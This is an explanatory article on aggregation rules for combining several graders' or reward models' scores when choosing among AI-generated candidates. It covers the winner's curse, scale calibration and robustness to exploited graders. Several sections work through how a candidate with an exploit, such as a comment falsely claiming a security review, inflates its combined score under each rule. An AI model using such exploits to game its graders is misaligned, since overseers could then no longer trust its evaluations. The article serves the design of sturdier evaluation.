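# Rules for combining several graders' scores when selecting among candidates

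## How do several graders' scores lead to a choice?

An aggregation rule combines several graders' scores into one score or verdict. AI developers need such rules because they often have many versions of an answer, program, prompt, or pipeline of AI models and want to keep a good one, but can't directly measure which are good. They rely on graders' scores instead. A grader can be a person, a suite of software tests, a large language model instructed to act as a judge, or a reward model, which is a neural network trained on human ratings to predict how much people would like a text.

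A developer has N candidates to choose among and k graders to score them. Nobody can observe a candidate's true quality when choosing, so the developer has only a table of scores, with N rows and k columns. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the computable score the proxy reward and the unseen quality the true reward.

Once a rule has combined each candidate's scores into one number, the developer can select candidates in two ways. Best-of-N selection keeps the candidate with the highest combined score. It always returns a candidate, even if the whole pool is bad, and only the order of the scores matters. Threshold acceptance keeps every candidate whose combined score, or number of approvals, reaches a fixed bar. It may return nothing or half the pool, and the level of the scores matters as well as their order. Some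 systems use both methods. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studies programs in which a language model rewrites its own instructions. Each round, the model writes four new versions, and the program keeps the best-scoring one only if it beats the current version.

A grader's score can be wrong because of random error or because of an exploit. Random error changes from one reading to the next, and it is common in language-model judges. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports an experiment in which judges scored each response ten times, and one rating in five, often more, differed from the judge's most frequent score for that response. An exploit is a feature of a candidate that raises a grader's score without raising true quality, and it persists when the grader scores the candidate again. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein,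 Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reports two cases from a panel of reward models. In the first, one model gave a good score to an off-topic reply and the others did not. In the second, every model gave a good score to a wordy reply that failed to answer the question. A good rule for combining scores can help in the first case, but no rule can detect the problem in the second from the scores alone.

Best-of-N selection can exploit a grader's biases without anyone intending it. In a large enough pool, some candidate will happen to be long, flattering, or formatted in a way the grader favors, and selection will pick it.

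### Why the highest score overstates quality

Suppose two candidates are both truly worth 6, and a single grader gives each of them either 5 or 7 with equal probability, independently. The grader is unbiased, because each candidate's score averages 6. There are four equally likely pairs of scores (5 and 5, 5 and 7, 7 and 5, 7 and 7), and the higher score is 7 in three of them. The winner's score therefore averages 6.5, so picking the higher score introduces an upward bias of half a point.

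The effect is called the winner's curse, after auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the version that applies whenever the option with the highest estimate is chosen. On average, that option turns out worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reprints Smith and Winkler's worked cases. When candidates have equal true quality and errors are normally distributed, the winner's score exceeds its quality on average by 0.56 standard deviations of the error for two candidates, 0.85 for three, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. Hu and Tang give 1.77 for sixteen. The gap keeps growing as candidates are added, though more slowly, and Khalaf and colleagues show that the chosen candidate's true quality can rise and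 then fall as the number of candidates grows.

Ben-Haim's notes also contain a short proof of the general case. It compares the winner's score with the score and quality of the truly best candidate.

1. The winner's score minus the winner's quality is at least the winner's score minus the best candidate's quality, because no quality is higher than the best one.
2. That is at least the best candidate's score minus the best candidate's quality, because no score is higher than the winner's.
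3. The last difference averages zero, since the scores are unbiased.

So the overestimate averages zero or more, whatever the shape of the errors.

The winner's score overstates its true value most when the candidates are equally good. When they differ a lot, the best one usually wins, and its score is unbiased. Smith and Winkler illustrated this with three candidates whose true values are spaced Δ apart, but their original figures were wrong. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives an overestimate of 0.54 standard deviations at Δ = 1 (the original table had 0.22) and 0.21 at Δ = 2. The best candidate wins 73% of the time at Δ = 1 and 92% at Δ = 2. The overestimate is larger, and shrinks more slowly as Δ grows, than the original paper suggests.

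Overestimating candidates does not always lead to a worse choice. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes several definitions of the winner's curse, including the selected option's estimate minus its own true value, and the highest estimate minus the true value of the best option. Regret, the shortfall from the best available option, is zero exactly when that option is chosen. If a grader overrates all N candidates by two points, best-of-N selection loses nothing, while threshold acceptance lets in candidates that should have failed. For the same reason, Smith and Winkler point out, correlation between the errors on different candidates shrinks the curse. In the example with scores of 5 and 7, if the grader is either generous to both candidates or harsh to both, the winner's score averages exactly 6. Correlation between different graders' errors on the same candidate has the opposite effect,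 because the graders tend to make the same mistakes and a second opinion adds little.

Threshold acceptance also biases accepted scores upward, even with a single candidate. For example, a rule might accept any change whose measured effect is positive. A change that truly makes a program worse by one standard deviation of the measurement error would pass only if the error were large enough to make its measured effect positive. Hu and Tang calculate that the accepted measurement would be too high by about 1.53 standard deviations on average, so the harmful change would be reported as an improvement.

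Their experiments suggest that the overstatement can be substantial. They ran GEPA, a program that rewrites a prompt many times and returns the version with the best score on a fixed set of validation questions, which acts as a single grader. With 16 validation questions, the measured improvement on one classification task was 38.8 points, but the real gain, on 600 questions GEPA had never used, was 19.2. On a second task, the measured improvement was 18.8 points and the real gain was 1.2. With 256 validation questions, the two figures differed by at most 3 points, partly because the larger set used up the budget after GEPA had found only three candidates, and a smaller pool has less of a winner's curse. Even so, the overstatement at 16 questions seems hard to dismiss.

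Averaging several graders' scores reduces the part of the chosen candidate's overestimate that comes from random error. If five graders err independently with the same standard deviation, the error of their mean has a standard deviation 1/√5 as large, or about 45%. The overestimate for three equal candidates then drops from 0.85 to 0.38 of a single grader's standard deviation. Averaging doesn't cancel the error from an exploit in this way, because more scores from a fooled grader repeat the same mistake. Selecting the highest score favours any candidate whose error is positive, whatever its source, which is why rules other than the mean are considered.

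### The rules

Let $x_1, \dots, x_k$ be the scores that the k graders give to one candidate, and let $\bar{x}$ be their mean. Six rules produce a combined score:

- Mean: $\bar{x} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_j x_j$.
- Median: the middle score once the scores are in order. For even k, the average of the two middle ones.
- Minimum rule, also called worst-case scoring: $\min_j x_j$.
- Variance penalty: $\bar{x} - \lambda v$, where $v = \frac{1}{k}\sum_j (x_j - \bar{x})^2$ and λ is a constant that the developer sets.
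- Standard-deviation version of the variance penalty: $\bar{x} - \lambda\sqrt{v}$.
- Lower confidence bound: $\bar{x} - z \cdot s/\sqrt{k}$, where $s^2 = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_j (x_j - \bar{x})^2$ and z sets the degree of caution. The usual z = 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence interval.

The other rules start from verdicts. A grader approves a candidate if its score is at least some bar t, and rejects it otherwise. (Many graders give a bare yes or no in the first place.)

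- Approval count: the number of graders that approve.
- Majority vote: accept if more than k/2 graders approve.
- Minority veto: reject if at least m graders reject, where m is a fixed number smaller than k/2.
- Single-grader veto: reject if any grader rejects, which is the case m = 1.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard formulas for the mean, the minimum rule and the variance penalty, and explains the reasoning behind each. If one grader overestimates a candidate and the rest judge it accurately, the mean will still be too high. The minimum rule avoids this problem as long as at least one grader does not overestimate. It also has no constants to tune, but it is very conservative. *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exams, uses this rule to grade each answer by the lowest score from three language-model judges.

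The variance penalty lowers a candidate's score when graders disagree, because disagreement may be a sign that something is wrong, as when one grader loves a candidate and the others don't. The penalty is symmetric, so a lone low score adds as much to it as a lone high score at the same distance from the mean. A good candidate with one harsh grader therefore gets the same penalty as a bad candidate with one fooled grader.

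The variance is also in squared units, so the effect of λ depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing all scores by ten divides the mean by ten but the variance by a hundred, so with the same λ the penalty is a tenth as large relative to the mean. The standard-deviation version avoids this because its penalty is in the same units as the scores. Eisenstein and colleagues use that version with λ = 1.

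For a fixed panel of $k$ graders, the lower confidence bound is the same rule as the standard-deviation penalty with $\lambda = z/\sqrt{k-1}$. With z = 1.96, λ is 0.98 for five graders and 0.28 for fifty. The penalty shrinks as the panel grows because the bound treats disagreement as sampling noise around a mean that more graders would estimate more precisely. A plain standard-deviation penalty is the same for a panel of five and a panel of fifty that divide in the same proportions. Which rule makes sense depends on whether the graders' errors are close to independent draws.

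Approval counts are used mostly in best-of-N selection. In *Multi-Agent Verification*, Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025) draw up to 16 or so answers from a language model, have other models each check different aspects of every answer and return true or false, and keep the answer with the most approvals. Ties occur because k graders allow only k + 1 totals. Numerical scores also tie more often than one would expect. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, scores cluster near the top of the scale. The paper uses a dataset of paired responses, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected", and on a 1–5 scale one judge, InternLM2.5 20B, gave the chosen response a strictly higher score in only 16.9% of pairs. On such a coarse scale, the median and the minimum tie more often than the mean, so using them in best-of-N selection requires a tie-break.

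### Where votes and scores coincide

Accepting a candidate when the lowest of its k scores is at least t is equivalent to letting any single grader veto it with a score below t, because the lowest score is at least t exactly when every score is.

When the number of graders k is odd, the median score is at least t exactly when a majority of graders approve at t. With five graders, for example, the median is the third-highest score. If it is at least t, so are the two scores above it, and at least three graders approve. If it is below t, so are the two scores below it, and at most two graders approve. The same argument works for any odd k, but the equivalence can fail when k is even. Scores of 4, 5, 7 and 8 have a median of 6, but only two of the four graders approve at t = 6, which is not a majority.

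The minority veto falls between the minimum and the median. A candidate has fewer than m rejections exactly when its m-th lowest score is at least t. That score is the minimum when m is 1, and the median when k is odd and m is (k + 1)/2. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 language models judge feedback on students' programs and settled on a veto by four. In terms of scores, this rule requires the fourth-lowest of 14 to be at least t.

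If all 14 graders answer, a veto by four and a requirement of 11 approvals are the same rule. The two can differ when a verdict is missing, because counting approvals in effect treats the missing verdict as a rejection, while counting rejections treats it as an approval. For example, if ten graders approve, three reject and one returns something unreadable, the candidate survives the veto but fails the approval requirement. In the data of Jain and colleagues, 9.7% of the verdicts were missing at first, so this problem comes up often.

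The equivalence applies only to whether a candidate passes the threshold t. A majority vote discards how far each score was above or below t, so it doesn't rank the candidates that pass. Ranking them by median score or by number of approvals can produce different winners, as the next example shows.

### Five graders, three candidates

Suppose five graders score candidates from 0 to 10, and the bar for approval is 6. Candidate A is decent, and every grader gives it a 6. Candidate B is slightly worse but contains an exploit that works on the fifth grader, so its scores are 5, 6, 5, 5 and 10. Candidate C is excellent, but the fifth grader misjudges it, so its scores are 9, 9, 8, 9 and 3.

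| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.0 | 6.2 | 7.6 |
| Median | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| Minimum | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | 6.00 | 4.32 | 4.88 |
| Standard-deviation version, λ = 1 | 6.00 | 4.26 | 5.27 |
| Lower confidence bound, z = 1.96 | 6.00 | 4.30 | 5.31 |
| Approvals at 6 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Majority vote | pass | fail | pass |
| Minority veto, two rejections | pass | fail | pass |
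| Single-grader veto | pass | fail | fail |

When the pool contains only A and B, the mean picks B, 6.2 to 6.0. The exploit earns B a 10 from the fifth grader, and that outweighs its four scores of 5 or 6. Every other scoring rule picks A.

When the pool is A and C, the mean and the median correctly pick C. The minimum, the variance penalty, its standard-deviation version and the lower bound all pick A. The approval count also picks A, 5 to 4, because it treats a score of 9 the same as a score of 6. With a bar of 6, the majority vote passes both candidates because both medians are at least 6, and the single-grader veto passes only A because only A's minimum is at least 6.

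The minimum ranks C below both A and B. Ranking it below B is the worse error, because in a pool of only B and C the minimum would select the candidate with the exploit over the excellent one. The variance penalty and the lower bound at least rank C above B.

For the rules that have settings, the choice depends a lot on them. The variance penalty would get both comparisons right, preferring A to B and C to A, with λ anywhere between about 0.06 and 0.29. The lower bound would too, with z between about 0.21 and 1.37. The failures on C therefore come from the amount of caution. The units matter as much as the constant. Putting the same scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and keeping λ = 0.5, the value Coste and colleagues used in their main best-of-N runs, gives A 0.600 and B 0.601 under the variance penalty, so the exploit narrowly wins again.

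The choice also depends on which candidates are in the pool. With all three present, the mean picks C, so the exploit in B doesn't affect the outcome. A weak rule causes harm when no other candidate is good enough to beat the inflated score.

The median gets everything right in this example because the numbers were contrived to make the rules disagree, so the example does not show that the median is the best rule. Which rule is right depends largely on the story attached to the numbers. Suppose C is a program with a security hole, and the fifth grader is the only one that checks for security holes. The scores are still 9, 9, 8, 9 and 3, and the median still picks C, but now the minimum rule is right. Or suppose the fifth grader is the only one able to follow the argument in B, and its 10 is deserved. No function of five numbers can distinguish a lone grader who is wrong from a lone grader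 who has noticed something. Choosing a rule means betting on which of these is more common, and that requires evidence about the graders.

### Putting scores on one scale

The discussion so far assumes that a 6 from one grader means the same as a 6 from another. This is often false for reward models because of how they are trained. Most learn from pairs of responses where a person said which was better. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which is usually used for such comparisons, the probability that response 2 beats response 1 for a prompt x is $\sigma(r(x, y_2) - r(x, y_1))$, where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any difference to a number between 0 and 1. Because the probability depends only on the difference between scores, adding a constant C(x) to every score for that prompt doesn't change it, so the training data cannot determine C(x). *Alternative Strategies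 for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) makes the same observation about the model in general, and fixes the constant by requiring all scores to sum to zero.

Two reward models can therefore agree perfectly on every comparison and still give scores five points apart on a given prompt. This doesn't affect a ranking by mean score, because each grader's constant adds the same amount to every candidate's mean for that prompt. It is a serious problem for the median and the minimum, which Eisenstein and colleagues call "meaningless" when the constants differ.

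The example shows how bad it can get. Take 5 points off everything the first two graders said, add 5 to everything the third and fourth said, and leave the fifth alone. No grader has changed its mind about any comparison. The scores are now:

| | Scores | Mean | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 11, 11, 6 | 6.0 | 6 | 1 |
| B | 0, 1, 10, 10, 10 | 6.2 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 4, 4, 13, 14, 3 | 7.6 | 4 | 3 |

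The means are unchanged. The median now ranks C last instead of first, and ranks B, which contains the exploit, at the top. The minimum, which had ranked C last, now ranks it first. When the constants are large compared with the differences between candidates, the minimum is just the score from the grader with the lowest constant, and the median is the score from the grader with the middle constant. Here that middle grader is often the fifth, which B had fooled. Each rule is then in effect using only one of the five graders, chosen by an accident of training. Penalties for disagreement also work less well, because part of the disagreement they measure now comes from differences between the constants.

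The mean is unaffected by the constants only when it is used to rank candidates for the same prompt. If the constants vary from prompt to prompt, a fixed threshold on the mean will be too strict for some prompts and too lax for others. So accepting candidates by a threshold requires scores from reward models of this kind to be on a common scale, whichever combining rule is used.

Eisenstein and colleagues fix the constant during training by adding a small term that pushes the two scores in each training pair to sum to zero. They also note that reward models trained on individual ratings, such as whether a single summary is factually accurate, don't have an undetermined constant. For reward models that are already trained, a developer can subtract from each grader's scores that grader's average over the N candidates for the prompt. On the shifted table, this restores the original rankings,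 with C first by median and A first by minimum. It can't restore the absolute level of the scores, though. A centred score measures how a candidate compares with this pool, so a fixed threshold will reject good candidates from strong pools.

Graders' scores can differ in scale as well as by a constant. Lifshitz and colleagues point out that reward models trained on different data use different numerical scales, and they give this as a reason for using yes-or-no verdicts. If one grader's scores spread over 100 points and another's over 10, the first grader will dominate the mean. The usual solution is to divide each grader's centred scores by their standard deviation, which makes them z-scores. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) does this for 12 language models that grade one another, and also tries a model with an additive severity offset for each grader. However, if a grader sees hardly any difference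 between the candidates, z-scores stretch its small, possibly random, differences to the same spread as every other grader's.

Some graders score much lower than others on the same scale. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models score student essays, including 977 on the 0 to 1000 scale used by Brazil's national exam. The models looked interchangeable by the usual statistic, correlation with human scores, which ranged from 0.47 to 0.56. But correlation doesn't detect a constant offset, and the harshest and most lenient models differed by an average of 219 points on the same essays. On a 10-point scale, that gap would be 2.2 points. If the first grader in the example were that much harsher, it would give A a 3.8, and a single-grader veto at 6 would reject all three candidates. A veto or minimum rule therefore lets the harshest grader decide far too often, simply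 because it is harsh.

Sunkavalli calibrated each judge on a sample of essays with human scores, and 30 to 100 essays were enough to remove most of the error that calibration could remove. In the worst case, the share of essays that a judge wrongly failed fell from 56% to 10%. This result comes from a preprint and was not part of the pre-registered analysis, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Calibration against human scores corrects the absolute level of the scores, which centring on the pool does not, so it suits accepting candidates who score above a threshold. Repeating the calls to a judge made the scores more stable but no more accurate.

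*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends a more elaborate approach for scores on a scale such as 1 to 10, the many-facet Rasch model from educational testing. It makes the probability of each score depend on the quality of the work, minus the difficulty of the task, minus the severity of the rater, minus a separate threshold for each step on the scale, so the steps need not be equal. The mean assumes they are equal, so that the distance from 6 to 10 is worth four times the distance from 5 to 6. B's lead over A depends on this assumption. If the fifth grader's 10 were really worth an 8 on an evenly spaced scale, B's mean would be 5.8 and A would win. Uneven steps don't affect the choice made by the median (for odd k) or the minimum, as long as all graders share the same scale. However, both are sensitive to graders having different offsets, which the mean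 tolerates.

It's better to ask all language-model judges for scores on the same ordinary scale, and then correct for severity, than to let each judge use its own scale and convert the scores to 0–100 afterwards. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of conversion by having one judge, GPT-5-mini, score the same responses on the same criteria under thirteen different number ranges. After rescaling, 14.2% of the scores differed by more than 10 points out of 100 from those given on a scale of 0 to 5. Some of that is presumably random error that any repeated scoring would show, but random error alone should affect all the ranges about equally. On a test of instruction-following, the share was 20.0% for a scale of 0 to 10 and 36.4% for the unusual range of 0.74 to 1.48. Tasks that call for judgment were more affected than tasks with a checkable answer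 (19.9% against 11.8%).

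## How far can one exploited grader raise a bad candidate?

Suppose k graders all give a bad candidate the same score, c. The pool also contains a near-copy of that candidate with an exploit that raises one grader's score to c + δ. The copy is no better than the original, so any rise in its combined score is error. Simple algebra gives the exact error for each rule, assuming the graders already share a scale.

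### One raised score

The mean rises by δ/k. The median stays at c when k is at least 3, because the middle score hasn't changed. The minimum also stays at c.

The penalties depend on how much the graders now disagree. The new mean is c + δ/k, so the exploited grader is (k−1)δ/k above it and each of the other k−1 graders is δ/k below it. The variance is

$$v = \frac{1}{k}\left[\frac{(k-1)^2\delta^2}{k^2} + (k-1)\frac{\delta^2}{k^2}\right] = \frac{(k-1)\delta^2}{k^2}.$$

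Under the variance penalty, the combined score therefore changes by

$$\frac{\delta}{k} - \lambda\,\frac{(k-1)\delta^2}{k^2}.$$

The first term grows in proportion to δ and the second in proportion to δ², so the exploit raises the candidate's score only when δ is small enough. The gain peaks at δ = k/(2λ(k−1)), where it is 1/(4λ(k−1)). It falls back to zero at twice that δ, and beyond that the exploit lowers the score.

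The standard-deviation version has no peak. The square root of v is δ√(k−1)/k, so the score changes by (1 − λ√(k−1))δ/k, and the exploit raises it only if λ is below 1/√(k−1). For the lower confidence bound, the sample variance s² is δ²/k, so the standard error s/√k is δ/k, the same amount as the rise in the mean. The bound therefore changes by (1−z)δ/k, and exploiting one grader raises it only if z is below 1, whatever the size of the panel.

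With five graders and the settings used in the last section, the changes are:

| Rule | Change | δ = 1 | δ = 2 | δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | δ/5 | +0.20 | +0.40 | +0.80 |
| Median | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | δ/5 − 0.08δ² | +0.12 | +0.08 | −0.48 |
| Standard-deviation version, λ = 1 | −δ/5 | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| Lower confidence bound, z = 1.96 | −0.192δ | −0.19 | −0.38 | −0.77 |

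Under this variance penalty, an exploit increases the combined score most, by 0.125, when it raises its grader's score by 1.25 points. Best-of-N selection would therefore favour modest exploits over large ones. On a 0 to 1 scale with the same λ, though, the peak is still at 1.25, so every exploit that fits on the scale increases the combined score. The largest, which takes a grader from 0 to 1, adds 0.12, compared with 0.20 under the mean. That is why the exploit in candidate B won again in the last section once the scores were on a 0 to 1 scale.

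The negative entries look like a bonus, but the same arithmetic applies when the fifth grader's higher score is deserved.

When a rule uses graders' approve-or-reject verdicts, fooling one grader adds at most one approval. In a majority vote, this changes the result only if the candidate was one approval short. If the rule lets any single grader veto a candidate, it changes the result only if the fooled grader was the only one rejecting.

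Real graders rarely agree exactly, so one exploited grader can raise the median, but only as far as the next score above it. With scores of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, an exploit that turns the 4 into a 10 raises the median from 6 to 7 and the mean from 6 to 7.2. The median's advantage is small here because the honest scores are spread out.

With five graders, two unreliable ones can shift the median, but not outside the range of the other three scores. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) uses the median of five language models' scores to rate medical answers for harm. The paper rightly prefers the median to the mean because, if one model gives 0.6 and the others about 0.1, the mean roughly doubles and the median stays the same. But it also claims that if two of the five graders are unreliable, the result equals the median of the other three. That is true when one errs upward and the other downward, but it can fail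 when both err in the same direction. If the reliable scores are 4, 5 and 6 and both unreliable graders give 10, the median of all five is 6 instead of 5.

### When the fooled grader was the only one that saw the fault

So far, the other graders have all detected that the candidate was bad. In the earlier example of a program with a security hole, only the fifth grader checks for the hole. This time the scores start at 6, 6, 6, 6 and 2, and the fifth grader then raises its score to 6 because of an added comment claiming that a security team has reviewed the program.

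| Rule | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Standard-deviation version, λ = 1 | 3.60 | 6 | 2.40 |
| Lower confidence bound, z = 1.96 | 3.63 | 6 | 2.37 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | 3.92 | 6 | 2.08 |
| Mean | 5.20 | 6 | 0.80 |
| Median | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The minimum, which gained nothing in the first case, now gains five times as much as the mean. The penalties were large because the fifth grader disagreed with the rest, and they disappear once it agrees. In general, if the lone grader starts g points below the others, the gains have the same form as before with the sign of the penalty reversed. The lower bound, for example, gains (1+z)g/k. The median gains nothing, but only because the hole never lowered it. With a bar of 6, every rule in the table except the median rejects the program before the comment is added and accepts it afterwards.

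Although every rule ends at 6, it matters which one had further to rise, because selection favors whatever raises the combined score. Under the minimum, the combined score rises by a full point when the lowest grader adds a point, and doesn't change when any other grader does. Under the mean, an extra point from any of the five graders raises it by a fifth of a point. The minimum therefore puts all the selection pressure on the harshest grader, which in this example is the only one checking for the fault.

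If a second grader had also noticed the hole, the scores would have been 6, 6, 6, 2 and 2, and fooling one of those two graders would leave the minimum at 2. Strict rules thus protect against an exploited grader only if another grader also catches the fault, which is the condition Coste and colleagues attach to the minimum rule. Having five graders doesn't guarantee that this condition is met, because only one of them may be able to catch a particular fault.

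### The breakdown point

The breakdown point is a standard statistical measure of how many bad values an estimate can tolerate. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) defines it as the smallest proportion of observations that someone would have to corrupt to push the estimate to infinity. It is 1/k for the mean of k scores, since a single score can move the mean to any value, and one half for the median. Trimmed means, which discard some of the highest and lowest scores and average the rest, fall in between, according to *On a Fast, Robust Estimator of the Mode*.

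One half is the best possible value among equivariant rules, which are rules where adding a constant to every score adds the same constant to the result. This restriction excludes rules like "always answer 5", which can't be corrupted but are useless because they ignore the scores.

By this measure the minimum is as fragile as the mean, because one absurdly low score sinks it. That seems odd after the first table, but the breakdown point counts pushes in both directions, and an exploit only pushes up. It helps to count the two directions separately. For a rule that uses the m-th lowest of k scores, an attacker must fool k − m + 1 graders to push the result up without limit, and only m to push it down without limit:

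- Minimum of five scores: five graders to push it up, one to push it down.
- Median of five scores: three either way.
- Fourth-lowest of 14, the score form of the minority veto in *Beyond Consensus*: 11 to push it up, four to push it down.

The two numbers always add up to k + 1, so increasing protection against inflated scores reduces protection against deflated ones by the same amount.

Many graders score on a bounded scale, so "without limit" is the wrong standard for how far one of them can raise the mean. If scores are clipped to a range of 0 to 10, one grader can shift the mean of five by at most 2 points. With k graders, the limit is the range of the scale divided by k. The limit is lower if the exploited grader would otherwise have scored the candidate above the minimum. For example, a grader can raise a 4 by only 6 points, which raises the mean of five by 1.2.

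Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, propose a measure that suits this situation better. They ask what share of the values someone must change to move the estimate by a chosen amount, and how far the estimate can move when a given number of values change. The classical breakdown point is the limiting case where the chosen amount goes to infinity. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) uses a similar definition, also based on a finite shift.

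With five graders, a 0 to 10 scale and a passing score of 6, the number of graders an attacker must fool depends on the rule and on the honest scores. If every honest score is 4, each fooled grader can raise the mean by at most 1.2 points, so the attacker needs two graders to raise it by the required 2 points. The median requires three and the minimum all five. If every honest score is 5, a single grader giving 10 raises the mean to exactly 6 and the candidate passes, while the median and the minimum still require three and five. The mean is therefore vulnerable mainly to candidates just below the passing score. Adding graders makes it harder to exploit, since with twenty graders the candidate with honest scores of 5 would need four fooled graders to pass, though that is still a fifth of the panel.

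Ke and Avella Medina work out their measures for a family called M-estimators, which includes compromises between the mean and the median. One of these, introduced by the statistician Peter Huber, works like the mean for graders close to the result but caps the influence of any grader further away than a distance h. When the other k−1 graders agree, an exploit gains δ/k, as under the mean, until the gain reaches a limit of h/(k−1). With five graders and h = 1, that limit is 0.25. Unlike the variance penalty, this rule never lowers a candidate's combined score when one grader's score rises.

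### Panels in which some scores are bad

The breakdown point describes a worst case, and Huber's contamination model adds probabilities to it. In this model, grader i usually gives a score centred on the true quality, but with probability $\alpha_i$ its score comes from some other distribution, which can be of any form. This covers an exploit, a crash or a grader that scores every candidate highly.

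Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *RoPoLL*, apply the model to panels of language-model judges. If a candidate's true quality is y and grader i's corrupted scores average $\mu_i$, the mean is off on average by

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \alpha_i(\mu_i - y).$$

Since $\mu_i$ can take any value, they conclude that the mean's error has no upper bound, however many graders there are. In their proof, one grader's corrupted score moves further away as the number of graders, $k$, grows, which cancels the mean's division by $k$.

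That isn't possible on a clipped scale, where the average error can't exceed the range times the average of the $\alpha_i$. So the theorem applies to reward models, whose scores have no fixed limits, and to programs that accept any number a judge writes. It is of little use for a judge whose scores the program forces to lie between 0 and 10. The error on such a scale can still be large. If 30% of the scores are corrupt, the mean can be off by up to 3 points on average, and adding graders with the same failure rate won't lower that limit.

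Acharya and colleagues replace the mean with the geometric median. Their judges rate several attributes of each response, such as helpfulness and correctness, so each judge's scores form a point with one coordinate per attribute. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' points. With a single attribute, it is the ordinary median. An algorithm finds it by starting from the mean, weighting each judge by one over its distance from the current estimate, taking the weighted mean, and repeating until the estimate settles. Judges far from the rest end up with little weight.

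They tested it with 13 open-weight models of 4 to 675 billion parameters on three datasets of rated responses. People supplied the reference ratings for HelpSteer 2 and HelpSteer 3, and GPT-4 supplied them for UltraFeedback. From the 13 models they formed four committees of three judges, then replaced individual judges' scores with corrupted ones at rates from 0 to 50%. The outcome was the root-mean-square error (RMSE), a measure of the typical distance between the combined score and the reference rating. (The HelpSteer 3 part is the least certain. The workshop paper reports 100 samples, while in a longer version Acharya and colleagues give 2,017.)

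The results depend heavily on the type of corruption:

- **Scores far off the scale.** Each corrupted score was the true rating plus 10, plus a random number from a distribution prone to enormous values. On HelpSteer 2 at 40% corruption, the mean's error was about 4,951 and the geometric median's about 9.2.
- **Each attribute set at random to the top or bottom of its scale.** For a committee with 38 billion parameters in total, at 30% corruption on HelpSteer 2, the error was about 1.45 for the mean and 1.18 for the geometric median, a reduction of 19%.
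- **All zeros, or the true ratings turned upside down.** The two rules stayed within 0.3 of each other.
- **No corruption.** The geometric median was worse by at most 6.4%, and typically by about 1%.

The first result is the largest improvement but probably the least useful. HelpSteer 2 ratings run from 0 to 4, so an error of 9.2 is also far too large, and a simple check that scores lie on the scale would have caught most of the corruption. The second is a fairer test, and 19% is a respectable gain for a change that takes almost no extra computation. The same committee also beat Mistral-Large-3, a single judge with 675 billion parameters, which had an error of 1.55. That comparison favors the committee, because 30% of the large judge's scores were corrupt too and there were no other judges' scores to offset them.

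The corruption that Acharya and colleagues observed in practice was all-zero scores, which their program records when a judge's reply is unreadable. This happened in 0.6% of cases on HelpSteer 2 and 3.4% on HelpSteer 3. The choice of rule made little difference under this kind of corruption. The corruption most like an exploit, a judge that gives nearly full marks to everything, appears only in a simulation with two attributes. There the mean drifted toward the top of the scale and the geometric median stayed with the majority, as the theory predicts. A test of this corruption on the real datasets would have been useful.

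Acharya and colleagues ran a control experiment to test whether the geometric median also helps against ordinary imprecision. They replaced a growing share of the judges' scores with the reference rating plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.8, clipped to the scale. All the rules became more accurate as more scores were replaced, which suggests that the real judges were less accurate than the noisy replacements. The mean was slightly more accurate than the other rules. Averaging is the right way to handle errors centred on the truth, so the case for the geometric median depends on the errors being biased.

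A panel of three can also tolerate only one bad score. If two are bad, the geometric median fails, whatever the long-run corruption rate. If judges fail independently at rate r, the chance of at least two failures is 3r² − 2r³, which is 3% at r = 10%, 22% at 30% and 50% at 50%. So at 50%, the top of the tested range, half of the responses had a corrupt majority.

The experiment also uses RMSE, which measures how well a rule estimates scores on typical responses, not how well it chooses a candidate. An equal error on every candidate counts toward the RMSE even though it doesn't change the ranking. One exploited candidate in a thousand hardly affects the RMSE, but best-of-N selection will pick it.

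As a rough calculation, suppose each grader independently has a 1% chance of being fooled by any given candidate. In a pool of 12,500 answers, the most that Coste and colleagues drew per prompt, about 600 would fool exactly one grader out of five. With three graders, about four candidates would fool two or more, which is enough to control the median. With five graders, a candidate has to fool at least three, and the expected number that do is only 0.12. Going from three graders to five seems well worth it for a large pool if the graders fail independently. Exploits that work on several graders at once would make these numbers much worse.

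### Trimmed means against adversaries

A trimmed mean drops the f highest and f lowest scores and averages the rest, as in some judged sports. Acharya and colleagues give the difficulty of choosing f as a reason to prefer the geometric median. If f is too small, bad scores remain, and if it is too large, the rule discards good ones.

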